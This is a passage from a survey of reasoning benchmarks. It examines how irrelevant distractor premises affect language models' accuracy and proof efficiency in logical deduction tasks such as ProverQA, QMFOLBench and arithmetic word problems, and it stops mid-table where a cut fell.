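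A weakness of this method is that a word that occurs only once can reveal that a rule is useless. A solver could discard "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is small" just because "small" appears nowhere else, including in the question. This is logically sound but requires only counting words, so ignoring the rule doesn't necessarily show that a model can plan a proof. ScaleLogic replaces real predicates with random five-letter strings, which removes clues based on meaning but not those based on word frequency.

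The broken proofs can leave similar traces. In ScaleLogic's simplest setting, each intermediate predicate in a complete chain occurs twice, as the conclusion of one step and the condition of the next. Deleting a rule from the middle leaves the predicates on either side of the gap with one occurrence each. These counts don't reveal the answer, because a solver would still have to find out which candidate the gap affects. In the settings with negation, about half of the breaks change a "not" instead, which leaves the counts unchanged.

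Disconnected facts are even easier to remove. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) describes a program that guides a language model's search for a proof. Before the search, the program scores every fact by its overlap with the rules. For each rule, a fact gets 0.25 for a shared subject, 0.25 for a shared predicate, and another 0.5 if the same subject and predicate occur together in both. The program adds up each fact's scores and discards any fact with a total of zero, because such a fact cannot start a derivation. The scoring needs only a standard grammar tool, not a language model. The program would discard "Otto is patient" from Mara's problem. But it would keep "Otto is a pilot" if the problem also contained "Every pilot is patient", so it would not remove the unrelated proof trees in FLD.

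A designer can hide the clue by using each new predicate more than once. Three rules could be added to Mara's problem:

- Every careful person is punctual.
- Every punctual person drinks tea.
- Every archivist drinks tea.

Both new predicates now occur twice. The rules are still safe, because they are all true if everyone is punctual and drinks tea. To dismiss them, a solver has to see that drinking tea implies nothing about keeping records, which is the ability the distractors are meant to test.

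### ProverQA

ProverQA combines formal checking with more natural text. Qi and colleagues created its 1,500 problems with the prover Prover9 and the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The 500 easy problems require one or two reasoning steps, the 500 medium ones three to five, and the 500 hard ones six to nine. The hard problems also require more backward inferences, such as concluding that a rule's condition is false because its consequence is false.

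The language model first writes a short background story around a name and a keyword, such as "Sawyer" and "elegant". A program then builds the logic backwards from the conclusion. It gives the conclusion a truth value, chooses a rule that could lead to it, and uses Prover9 to calculate the truth values the rule's facts must have. Each of those facts becomes the target of another rule, until the proof is long enough. Finally, the language model assigns meanings to the symbols and writes the sentences to fit the story.

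Qi and colleagues add two types of distractor. The simpler type is a fact or rule from the same subject area about somebody else, so a problem about Sawyer might include a sentence about another dancer. The more complex type concerns the reasoning chain but leads only to an uncertain result. Their example is the rule (d₁ ⊕ d₂) → f₁, where f₁ is a fact that the proof needs and ⊕ means "one or the other, but not both". The problem states d₁ and leaves d₂ open.

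In Mara's case, the rule might be "If Mara is either a pilot or a sailor, but not both, then she is careful", along with the fact that she is a pilot. The condition holds only if Mara is not a sailor, which the problem doesn't settle, but a hasty reader may assume that it holds. The addition doesn't change the answer, for the same reason that a rule with a new predicate doesn't: if we suppose that Mara is a sailor, the condition is false and the rule is true, whether or not she is careful. It is also harder to dismiss than a rule that never applies, because half of its condition is known.

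The method is most likely to fail when the language model turns the symbols into text. The model writes two versions of each rule, one about everybody and one about the main character, and uses the general version if it agrees with common sense. The general version might contradict a distractor about another person, even if the narrower version would not. The meanings chosen for the predicates can also create connections that the symbols lack, for instance if one predicate becomes "is a poet" and another "is a writer". Zheng and colleagues object that it is unclear whether ProverQA's sentences preserve the original logic, and they check their own text by translating it back into symbols.

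Human paraphrasing carries the same risk. Clark and colleagues asked crowdworkers to reword RuleTaker's sentences, and automatically rejected versions that left out an attribute or introduced another. In their example, "Alan is blue" becomes "He often feels rather blue". The new sentence is about his mood, but a check that only matches words will accept it because "blue" is still there.

To find out how much the distractions mattered, Qi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on three versions of the benchmark. They asked it to reason step by step and measured answer accuracy:

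| Version of the problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractions, shuffled premises | 94.2% | 79.4% | 50.0% |
| No distractions, shuffled premises | 94.4% | 82.2% | 57.4% |
| No distractions, premises in proof order | 95.6% | 87.4% | 62.4% |

With the distractors removed, GPT-4o solved one more easy problem, 14 more medium ones and 37 more hard ones. The effect grew with the length of the proof, but most of the hard problems it got wrong must have been difficult for other reasons. Even with no distractors and the premises in order, it failed on more than a third of the hard problems. It solved every PrOntoQA problem in the same study, so PrOntoQA's standard distractors were no longer an obstacle. Newer reasoning models can handle many more distractors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98.78% right on Zheng and colleagues' problems with twenty distractor rules.

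Putting the premises in order helped GPT-4o by another five points on both the medium and the hard problems. Earlier, InstructGPT did much worse on Saparov and He's five-step problems when the rules came in the reverse of proof order. A designer who reshuffles all the premises after adding distractors may therefore be testing the effects of both order and distractors. It is safer to shuffle the needed premises once and then insert the distractors between them, so the needed premises stay in the same relative order in every version. Qi and colleagues did not test distractions with the premises in proof order, so their results can't show whether distractions do more harm when the premises are out of order.

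This ablation is also hard to interpret because it changed the length of the problems. Qi and colleagues removed the distractions without replacing them, so some of the 7.4 points gained on the hard problems may come from the shorter text. Replacing the distractions with filler of the same length would have separated the two effects, provided that the filler passed the same label check as the distractors. Disconnected rules about other people, written in the style of the story, would make a stricter comparison than sentences about copper wire in a story about a dancer, which are easy to skip.

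Another way to control for length is to pad the needed sentences. Wang and colleagues did this to test whether some problems took longer to train on because of their logic or just their wording. They rewrote rules of the form "If Alice is X, then Alice is Y" as "If Alice is X and True, then Alice is Y or False", which means the same. The padding added little to the training a model needed. At depth 24, problems whose rules had real "and" conditions took 3.8 times as many training steps as the padded ones. Padding of this kind lengthens a problem without giving the model more premises to choose between.

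## Do irrelevant rules lower accuracy on formal deduction?

Connected distractors lower the accuracy of most models on formal deduction, but the strongest models of early 2026 lose only a point or two. The main evidence comes from QMFOLBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2026. Unlike ProverQA's ablation, it controls for length, and it tests five levels of distraction.

### How QMFOLBench works

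The generator starts with a chain of rules, one for each step of proof depth. It then widens the chain by adding extra conditions or alternative outcomes to randomly chosen rules. Width is the number of "and"s and "or"s in the rules. A small problem with depth 2 and width 2 might contain these rules:

- Everyone who is an archivist and has training is careful.
- Every careful person keeps records or is on leave.

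Together, the rules imply that every archivist with training keeps records or is on leave. The generator uses this combined rule to write problems labeled True, False and Unknown. If the facts are that Mara has training and is not on leave, then "If Mara is an archivist, she keeps records" is True, and "Mara is an archivist and does not keep records" is False. If the only facts are that Mara is an archivist and has training, "Mara keeps records" is Unknown, because she might be on leave.

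The generator makes each distractor in one of two ways, chosen at random. The first is to copy a needed rule and replace one of its predicates with a new one. The new predicate can be the conclusion, as in "Everyone who is an archivist and has training is punctual", which does not help the proof, or a condition that the facts do not meet, as in "Everyone who is a sailor and has training is careful". The second is to write a new rule that links a predicate from the needed rules to between one and four new predicates, such as "Every careful person is a swimmer or a dancer".

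DeepSeek-V3.2 then translated the formulas into English sentences about food, animals, universities or mathematics, and translated those sentences back into formulas. The theorem prover Vampire computed the label from the new formulas, and Zheng and colleagues kept only the problems whose label matched the intended one. Errors in the two translations could cancel out and go undetected, but a manual inspection of 50 problems found no such case. The check would also accept a mistranslated distractor that didn't change the label, such as one that had become a shortcut.

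Depth and width each take the values 5, 10, 15 and 20. With three labels, four topics and five distractor counts, this gives 960 configurations. The benchmark has three problems for each configuration, or 2,880 in total. Each distractor count therefore has 576 problems, with the same mix of depths, widths, labels and topics. The number of rules needed to solve a problem equals its depth, so twenty distractors are four times the number of needed rules at depth 5 and equal to it at depth 20.

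### Accuracy with up to twenty distractors

The table gives answer accuracy in per cent for each number of distractors. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Reasoning | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 99.65 | 99.31 | 98.61 | 98.78 | 98.78 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | high | 98.09 | 98.26 | 97.40 | 96.88 | 96.35 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | on | 92.36 | 92.19 | 90.97 | 89.06 | 89.76 | −2.6 |
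| Qwen3.5-27B | on | 97.22 | 94.10 | 92.19 | 89.58 | 87.85 | −9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 85.94 | 82.12 | 78.99 | 76.56 | 76.56 | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 76.74 | 69.62 | 61.98 | 58.68 | 50.35 | −26.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 68.06 | 63.02 | 60.94 | 54.86 | 54.69 | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | 87.67 | 82.64 | 73.09 | 71.53 | 66.15 | −21.5 |

Every model scored lower with twenty distractors than with none, but a high score without distractors did not guarantee a small drop. Qwen3.5-27B scored almost five points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on when there were no distractors, but two points lower when there were twenty.

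Turning reasoning on greatly reduced the loss of accuracy in the two models that Zheng and colleagues tested both ways. DeepSeek-V3.2's loss fell from 21.5 points to 2.6, and GPT-5.4's fell from 13.4 to 1.7. The 13.4-point drop may understate the harm, because GPT-5.4 with reasoning off answered Unknown to 87.7% of the False problems across the whole benchmark, which left it little accuracy to lose on them. Reasoning does not guarantee robustness, since Qwen3-32B lost more than any other model even though it had reasoning on.

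A distractor can cause an error even if the model never uses it. In one problem about food, one rule was that perishable food served hot has certain properties, and the other premises implied that all food is perishable. Qwen3-32B solved it without distractors, but when fifteen were added, it failed to infer that all food is perishable, concluded that the rule might not cover some items, and answered Unknown.

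For some models, increasing the size of the proof lowered accuracy more than adding distractors did. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on scored 13 points lower on the largest problems (depth and width 20) than on the smallest (depth and width 5), a drop five times as large as the one from adding twenty distractors. Qwen3.5-27B lost about nine points from each change.

### The effect of length

Twenty distractors add an average of 603 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), counted with Qwen3-32B's tokenizer. To test the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of placeholder text to the problems without distractors. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 76.74% to 75.69%, which is 6 fewer correct answers on 576 problems. With the distractors, it gave 152 fewer correct answers, a drop of about 26 percentage points. Chance variation in samples of this size could hide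 a length effect of several points, but not one of 26, so longer text explains little of this model's drop.

The control covers only one model, and its placeholder text is easier to skip than disconnected rules would be. Unlike placeholder text, real distractors also give the model more rules to search through and more chances to choose a wrong step.

### Are the smallest drops real?

The drops for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are small enough that they might be due to chance. Their accuracies correspond to 2 errors in 576 problems for Gemini without distractors and 7 with twenty, and to 11 and 21 errors for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. If the two sets of problems were independent samples and distractors had no effect, a gap at least as large as GPT-5.4's would arise about one time in ten, and one at least as large as Gemini's nearly one time in five (Fisher's exact test). Neither drop would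 be significant at the usual 5% level.

Each problem with distractors has a counterpart without them that uses the same proof, so the two sets are not independent. Some proofs are hard with or without distractors, and an unpaired test treats this variation as noise. A paired test, such as McNemar's, compares the number of answers that went from right to wrong when distractors were added with the number that went from wrong to right. It leaves out problems where the result did not change. If distractors had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely.

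GPT-5.4 made ten more errors with twenty distractors, so the answers that changed from right to wrong must outnumber those that changed from wrong to right by ten. This drop in accuracy is significant at the 5% level only if no more than five answers got better. If ten got worse and none got better, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 0.2%. If 21 got worse and 11 got better, it is about 11%. Zheng and colleagues chart the changes in both directions and find that answers got worse more often than they got better, but they report no significance test.

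For Gemini, no possible combination of worse and better answers meets the standard. Even if five answers got worse and none got better, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The intermediate levels strengthen the evidence that distractors hurt GPT-5.4. It made 11, 10, 15, 18 and 21 errors as the number of distractors rose from 0 to 20, and the probability of such a rise by chance is about 2% under the Cochran–Armitage test for a steady trend. For Gemini, which made 2, 4, 8, 7 and 7 errors, the probability is about 8%. These figures are rough because the 576 problems at each level contain only 144 different logical structures, each repeated in all four topics, and a model that fails on one version may well fail on the others. Distractors probably lower GPT-5.4's accuracy by a percentage point or two, while Gemini's true loss could be zero.

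Some answers improved when distractors were added. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered Unknown to a problem about animals whose correct answer was False, then solved the same problem with five distractors added. Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking. A simpler explanation is randomness, since each model answered each problem only once and GPT-5.4 ran at a setting where its output varies between attempts. Repeating the problem without distractors would show how often its answer changes by chance.

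### Disconnected rules

The November 2026 study by Islam and colleagues used disconnected distractors around the four-step chain and replaced meaningful predicates with random strings. Every model received the same 20 prompts for each number of distractors.

Nine of the sixteen models never fell below 95% accuracy, even with 128 distractors, including Mistral 7B, a small model without a reasoning mode. Of the other seven, Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% with 32 distractors, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. The remaining five fell below 95% only at 128 distractors, where three of them scored 80%. Islam and colleagues stopped testing most models once accuracy fell below 95%, so Llama and the DeepSeek model have no score at 128.

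With only 20 prompts, one error gives a score of 95% and two errors put a model below the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 98% at all eight levels would have about a 39% chance of falling below it at least once. Llama's two errors could therefore be due to chance, though the DeepSeek model's seven almost certainly are not. A perfect score is also inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval for 20 correct answers out of 20 extends down to 84%. This study could not detect a drop as small as GPT-5.4's on QMFOLBench.

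### Does connection explain the difference?

Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell nine points on QMFOLBench with at most four distractors per needed rule. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made no errors on the four-step chain with 32 per needed rule. This suggests that connected rules, like those in QMFOLBench, do more harm than disconnected ones, like those in the chain.

A plausible reason is that when the irrelevant rules are disconnected from the chain, a model that starts from the given fact will find only one rule that applies at each step. The disconnected rules make that rule harder to find, but they never give the model a second applicable rule, as connected distractors often do.

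The two studies also differ in many other ways, however:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors | Up to 20, connected | Up to 128, disconnected |
| Needed rules | 5 to 20, with "and" and "or" | 4, each with one condition and one result |
| Correct answer | True, False or Unknown, equally often | Always True |
| Vocabulary | Meaningful words | Random strings |
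| Models | Six, including three commercial ones | Sixteen open-weight models, none above 27 billion parameters |
| Problems per distractor count | 576 | 20 |

The difference in labels could matter a great deal. The correct answer in Islam and colleagues' distractor condition is always True, so a model that always answers True gets a perfect score. Their models tuned for short answers usually answered True even when a premise contradicted the chain, so many of the models they tested may have been biased toward True. True problems are also easier for most models in QMFOLBench. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, got 98.1% of the True problems right and 86.4% of the False ones. A fairer comparison would use only the True problems from QMFOLBench.

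Proof depth could matter just as much, since a model has more chances to make a mistake in a twenty-step proof than in a four-step one. Vocabulary might also contribute. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on scored 96.67% on QMFOLBench's university problems but only 77.92% on the mathematical ones, where it often relied on outside knowledge about numbers. Models have no such knowledge about random strings, so they can't make that error with them. To isolate the effect of connection, an experimenter would have to add the same number of connected or disconnected rules to the same problems and test the same models on both versions, which neither study did.

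### Large programs with few needed rules

Disconnected rules may sometimes lower accuracy. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests whether models can decide if a query follows from a program in Prolog, a programming language based on facts and rules. In its main benchmark, deeper proofs come with longer programs, so the effects of depth and length are hard to separate.

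They therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and queried each one at several depths. A shallow query concerns an intermediate result, so most of the program is irrelevant to it. They gave these queries to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models, all released between February and April 2026. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Proof depth of the query | Program of matching depth | Program of depth 10 |
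|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.13% | 85.50% |
| 2 | 99.13% | 83.25% |
| 4 | 97.75% | 77.25% |
| 6 | 89.50% | 76.50% |
| 8 | 84.25% | 74.74% |
| 10 | 69.75% | 68.25% |

At depth 0, the model only needs to check whether the query is among the stated facts, yet accuracy was almost 14 points lower in the large program. At depth 10, where the programs in both columns are equally large, the scores differ by only 1.5 points, so the gap at shallower depths is unlikely to come from an accidental difference between the two sets of programs.

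Al-Negheimish and colleagues attribute the gap to the length of the context. But the extra text consists of unneeded facts and rules, and the study did not test neutral filler of the same length, so distraction explains the gap equally well. A typical depth-10 program in their main benchmark has 95 rules and 268 facts. Only one rule defines each predicate, so most of these statements share no predicate with the proof of a shallow query. If these statements caused the gap, large numbers of disconnected premises can lower accuracy considerably.

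One possible reason is that the model fails to find a statement it needs. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* describes this failure in word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. It also occurred in the longest Prolog programs, at depth 22, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable queries because it found no support for some condition, although the program contained that support each time.

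Unfinished answers may explain another part of the gap. Two of the four models belong to the Qwen3.5 family, whose models often ran out of output tokens on depth-10 programs in the main benchmark. Islam and colleagues excluded cut-off answers from their accuracy figures, so such answers could not lower their models' accuracy.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests some newer models on arguments whose conclusions new information can overturn. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 57.5% of the tasks in the five simplest configurations and 35.0% in the five most complex, while Qwen3.8-27B completed 50.0% and 28.7%. The number of distractors varies between configurations, but so do the length of the derivations, the branching and the number of conflicts, so we can't tell how much of the drop, if any, is due to distractors.

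### Noise in a medical ontology

All of these results concern answer accuracy. In January 2026, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant axioms on whole proofs. They gave o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, conclusions from the medical terminology Snomed CT. The model had to select the axioms it needed, simplify them, and write a proof that a program could check step by step.

The input always contained one complete support set, plus one to twenty noise axioms for each needed axiom. At the highest level, a conclusion that needed ten axioms came with 200 noise axioms. The "selection score" in the table is the number of axioms that are both needed and selected, divided by the number that are needed, selected, or both. A model that selects all ten needed axioms and two others scores 10/12, or 83%.

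| Needed axioms : noise | Output in the required format | Selection score | Valid steps | Proof accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 91.98% | 99.49% | 92.33% | 80.30% |
| 1:5 | 80.57% | 95.49% | 93.87% | 73.13% |
| 1:10 | 78.28% | 87.71% | 90.50% | 64.30% |
| 1:20 | 61.71% | 78.96% | 88.60% | 56.00% |

The last three columns cover only outputs in the required format. If badly formatted outputs count as failures, the share of correct proofs fell from about 74% to 35%. The additional format failures alone would have lowered the share to about 50%, even if proof accuracy had stayed at 80.30%. Worse proofs account for the other 15 points.

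Among the well-formatted outputs, the selection score fell by about 20 points, while the share of valid steps fell by less than four points. With more noise, o4-mini apparently had more trouble choosing the right axioms than drawing valid inferences from the ones it chose.

These results are harder to interpret than QMFOLBench's. Yang and colleagues had no condition without noise, so their experiment shows the effect of adding more noise rather than the effect of having any. They also didn't control for length and selected the noise only by its similarity to the question, so the drop in accuracy could come from that similarity, from dead ends or from having hundreds of axioms to read.

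The limit of 5,000 tokens per response may also have contributed, since a model that spends many tokens sorting through irrelevant axioms may run out before it finishes the proof. Yang and colleagues tried a limit of 10,000 tokens, with axioms written in ordinary English and one irrelevant axiom for each needed one. The share of outputs in the required format rose only from 84.00% to 85.42%. But this was the lowest level of noise, so a higher limit might have helped more at the ratio of 1:20.

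## Does a distractor do more harm when it resembles the question?

Models tend to make more errors and take more unnecessary steps when distractors mention the same people or objects as the question. Resemblance itself may not be the cause, because a premise about the same person or object is often also easier to use in an inference. The most detailed evidence comes from arithmetic word problems that Opedal and colleagues generated in 2025.

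### From word problem to logic program

Opedal and colleagues represent each word problem as a logic program, a set of facts and inference rules that a computer can run. "Ryan has 5 cats" becomes the fact cont(Ryan, 5, cat), where "cont" means possession. "Eleanor has 3 more cats than Ryan" becomes comp(Eleanor, Ryan, 3, cat). Other predicates represent gifts ("Bob gave 2 apples to Alice"), rates ("Each of Alice's baskets contains 4 apples") and equal differences between two pairs of people. Each fact also has a time step, because gifts change what people own.

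Every problem uses the same rules. One rule adds a difference to a known quantity, so the two facts above imply that Eleanor has 8 cats. The facts must not contradict each other, so the problem could not also include "Andreas has 7 cats" and "Eleanor has 3 more cats than Andreas", which together imply that she has 10.

The generator chooses a conclusion and a shortest proof of it, then writes down only the premises that proof uses. To add distractors, it chooses other conclusions and generates premises for them in the same way. Opedal and colleagues show mathematically that the original proof is still a shortest one after these additions. The generator adds a single irrelevant premise, one irrelevant proof tree, or three such trees.

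The distractors also overlap with the question to different degrees across four conditions. If the question is how many telescopes Bernhard has, the distractors in the first condition mention neither Bernhard nor telescopes. In the second, they mention other people's telescopes, and in the third, other things Bernhard owns. In the fourth, they mention telescopes owned by people such as "Bernhard's student", so the object matches and the name partly matches. When the object doesn't match, the generator picks a related one, such as binoculars, so even the distractors in the first condition somewhat resemble the question.

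### Accuracy on the word problems

Opedal and colleagues tested two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt included five sample proofs, each as short as possible. The table gives answer accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four degrees of overlap.

| Version of the problems | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
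|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 65.0 | 52.8 | 63.4 | 99.4 |
| One irrelevant premise | 60.8 | 43.4 | 62.2 | 98.2 |
| Control for one premise | 54.0 | 48.4 | 76.2 | 98.4 |
| One irrelevant tree | 52.6 | 35.6 | 58.7 | 98.0 |
| Control for one tree | 58.6 | 40.2 | 72.2 | 98.6 |
| Three irrelevant trees | 41.0 | 23.5 | 50.1 | 97.6 |
| Control for three trees | 52.4 | 30.6 | 65.4 | 98.6 |

Each control problem has as many premises as the problem with distractors, but its solution needs all of them. This is stricter than an ordinary length control because the extra premises lengthen both the text and the proof. With three irrelevant trees, Llama scored 11 points below its control and Qwen 7 points below, even though the problems with distractors took fewer steps to solve. Longer text therefore can't explain these gaps.

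QwQ's results are harder to interpret because it did better on the control problems than on the shorter problems without distractors, the opposite of what we would expect if longer proofs are harder. Something other than difficulty, perhaps the format of its answers, may have affected its scores. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than two points in total, and its one-point gap from the control with three trees is within the margin of error.

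Accuracy was lower when the distractors shared an object or a person with the question than when they shared neither, and sharing a person usually caused the larger drop. Opedal and colleagues point out that this difference may arise partly because the distractors' objects were related to the question's object even when they didn't match it. If binoculars already distract a model from a question about telescopes, replacing them with telescopes will have less effect.

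### Detours in correct solutions

Accuracy does not measure how much irrelevant work a model did before reaching a right answer. All four models often wrote more tokens than the shortest proof required, but an answer can be long because it is wordy, even if every inference in it is necessary. Opedal and colleagues therefore count statements instead of words.

A checking program looks up the fact that each sentence in a model's proof expresses, then compares these facts with those in the shortest proof. The lookup works because each fact in the logic program has a fixed set of sentences that can express it, and no sentence can express two different facts. In a manual check of 20 examples, the checking program classified 99.2% of each small model's statements correctly. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 did not keep to the required sentences, so this measure covers only Llama and Qwen.

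Suppose the problem about Eleanor's cats also contains two distractors:

- Eleanor has 2 dogs.
- Otto has 6 more dogs than Eleanor.

The shortest proof contains three statements: the two facts about cats and the conclusion that Eleanor has 8 cats. If a model also restates both facts about dogs and concludes that Otto has 8 dogs, it writes six statements, and its proof efficiency is 3/6, or 50%. If it restates the facts about dogs but infers nothing from them, its efficiency is 3/5, or 60%. Repeated statements count once, and a sum such as 5 + 3 = 8 does not count separately.

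A model might mention an irrelevant premise only to dismiss it, so Opedal and colleagues also calculate efficiency for derived statements alone. The shortest proof has one derived statement. The model that works out how many dogs Otto has derives two statements, so it scores 1/2. The model that only repeats the irrelevant facts derives one, so it scores 1/1.

The next table gives both versions in per cent, for problems with three irrelevant trees that the model answered correctly.

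| Model | Statements counted | No overlap | Same object | Same person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 60.2 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Derived only | 71.8 | 50.3 | 63.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All | 43.7 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Derived only | 57.3 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 46.2 |

About half the premises in these problems are irrelevant, so a solver that wrote out every premise and every intermediate result, with no plan, would score roughly 50%. Counting all statements, Llama beat 50% only when the distractors had no overlap with the question, and Qwen never did. The models' proofs rarely matched the shortest proof exactly. Llama's did in 15 of 500 problems without overlap, and in none when both the object and part of the name matched.

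The lower efficiency came from extra statements. Resemblance did not make the models leave out more of the statements they needed. Llama wrote down between 83% and 86% of the shortest proof in every condition, and Qwen about 74%. These figures exclude the problems that the models got wrong, where resemblance may have done a different kind of harm.

Opedal and colleagues suggest that models use words shared with the question to guide their search. This is often sensible, since a person asked about Bernhard's telescopes would also look first for sentences about Bernhard or telescopes. It helps models avoid distractors that look different from the question, but leads them to do unnecessary work when the distractors resemble it.

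Models reasoned less efficiently in every condition when the request gave them the answer in advance, as in "Show that Yanick has 5 drones" instead of "How many drones does Yanick have?" Without overlap, Llama's efficiency fell from 60.2% to 45.3%. Opedal and colleagues had expected this, because most word problems in training data ask for a number.

### Evidence hidden among similar sentences

Researchers often test models on long inputs by padding a problem with text from another source, but a model may recognise the padding by its style. In *Logic Haystacks* (February 2025), Sileo tested whether this makes the task easier by hiding the same evidence in two kinds of text.

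The model receives a numbered list of sentences and a hypothesis, and has to find the lines that together contradict the hypothesis. In Sileo's example, the list is:

- L0: Everyone who is happy is rich.
- L1: Mary is happy.
- L2: Nina is rich.

The hypothesis is "Mary is not rich", and the right answer is L0 and L1. Sileo scores the choice with the formula Yang and colleagues use for their selection score, so a model that chose L1 and L2 would get 1/3.

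Sileo built the lists by repeatedly merging smaller ones and using the prover Vampire to find contradictions. Whenever two lists conflicted, the program deleted one of the sentences responsible and checked again. It also ran a deletion test on the evidence to check that each example had a single right answer. The generator used a limited vocabulary, so the same names and predicates recurred throughout a list.

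The lists ranged from 8 to 2,048 sentences. To shorten one, Sileo deleted distractors at random and kept the evidence, so the required reasoning stayed the same. For the comparison, Sileo replaced the generated distractors with random sentences from essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham.

The models did much worse with generated distractors than with essay sentences, even when one line was enough to contradict the hypothesis. When two lines were needed, no model scored above 20% in a list of 1,024 sentences. Gemini 1.5 Flash did far better than the others at finding a single line among generated sentences, a difference that essay padding would have largely hidden. Length probably doesn't explain why the generated distractors were harder, because both versions had the same number of sentences and an essay sentence is usually longer than a generated one such as "Mary is happy".

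The wrong lines that models chose often shared words with the hypothesis without clearly contradicting it. But the models also often chose essay sentences when essays were the padding, so a difference in style did not fully prevent errors.

These scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, since all of the models tested (three sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini) date from 2024. The prompt also told them to answer without explanation, although Sileo reports that letting them reason step by step made no drastic difference in early trials. The newer o4-mini scored 79% on premise selection at Yang and colleagues' highest noise level, which suggests that selecting premises had become easier but was not solved. However, that task differed in other ways and had no dissimilar padding for comparison.

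### More distractors of the same kind

In *SylloBio-NLI*, Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the number of distractors but not how closely they resembled the question. They took facts about genes from Reactome, a database of biological pathways (chains of reactions in the body), and turned them into short arguments of 28 forms. A typical argument has the premises "Every member of Diseases of hemostasis pathway is a member of Disease pathway" and "Gene GP1BB is a member of Diseases of hemostasis pathway". It follows that GP1BB is a member of the Disease pathway.

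Each problem contained between zero and five added distractors, such as a statement that every member of one viral pathway belongs to another. This has the same form and general subject as a needed premise, but it is not about the gene or its pathways. In one task, the model only had to decide whether the conclusion followed. In the other, it also had to name the premises it had used.

Four of the eight open-weight models, all from 2023 or 2024, gave usable answers rarely or inconsistently, so Wysocka and colleagues analysed the effect of distractors on the other four. On the first task, distractors had little consistent effect. When Gemma-7B received no worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy was 42% without distractors and 34% when averaged over zero to five distractors. The drop occurred because fewer of its answers were in the required format (64%, down from 79%). Accuracy among the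 answers in that format was about 53% in both cases.

The second task showed more harm. Without worked examples, accuracy declined significantly as distractors increased in 14 of the 28 combinations of a model and a basic form of argument, and rose significantly in two. These results are rank correlations, which measure how consistently accuracy changed, not by how much. A correlation of −1 means that accuracy fell with every added distractor, whether the total drop was half a point or fifty points.

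The version of the second task with worked examples also includes an example with a flawed answer. The example's conclusion, "Gene PKQQ is a member of Infectious disease pathway", is already one of the premises, so that premise alone is a support set. The answer given to the model nevertheless includes a second premise, about what all members of that pathway belong to. The prompt thus teaches the model to select an unnecessary premise, which the task penalises.

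### Resemblance and usability change together

None of these experiments varies how closely a distractor resembles the question while holding fixed whether a model can draw an inference from it. For example, suppose that Mara is careful and that everyone who is careful and patient is punctual. Adding "Mara is patient" lets a model infer that she is punctual, which is a dead end if the question is about her records. Adding "Otto is patient" permits no such inference, because nothing says that Otto is careful. Changing the name makes the sentence resemble the question less, but it also removes the dead end.

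The object matters similarly in Opedal and colleagues' word problems, where one rule for comparing two pairs of people applies only if both comparisons concern the same object. For example, "Eleanor has 3 more cats than Ryan" and "Otto has 3 more cats than Mara" together imply that the two differences are equal. If Otto and Mara have dogs instead, the rule does not apply. Distractors about the same object as the needed premises can therefore combine with them to allow new inferences.

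This may be why the efficiency of derived statements fell so much when distractors shared an object, by about 22 points for Llama and 17 for Qwen, compared with 9 and 6 when they shared a person. Sharing only a person is the cleaner test of resemblance, since the rules for comparisons give no way to combine Eleanor's cats with her dogs. Efficiency over all statements still fell in that case, by 13 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen. This is the best evidence here that resemblance does some harm of its own, but it comes from two small models, and a model could still try to add up Eleanor's pets.

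The same problem is worse in Logic Haystacks. Its generated distractors share names, predicates and sentence patterns with the evidence, and some permit further inferences. The essay sentences usually have none of these properties. The examples with one line of evidence are more informative about resemblance, because the model doesn't need to build a chain and so is less likely to follow a dead end. But even in these examples, the essays differ from the evidence in both vocabulary and style.

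The table shows what each study varied. It includes the two earlier studies that used many distractors of a single kind.

| Study | Resemblance to the question | Usability in inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Opedal and colleagues | Four degrees of overlap | Always some dead ends, and possibly more when the object matches |
| Sileo | Similar sentences or essay text | Often usable if similar, rarely if from essays |
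| Wysocka and colleagues | Same subject and sentence form throughout | Apparently unusable, judging by the printed examples |
| Yang and colleagues | Always chosen for similarity | Not controlled |
| Zheng and colleagues | Not varied | A mixture of dead ends and rules that never apply |

### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would add each of the following kinds of rule to the same problems. The question is again whether Mara keeps records. The needed premises imply that she is careful, but none of them is about sailors.

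| What the rule permits | Little resemblance | Strong resemblance |
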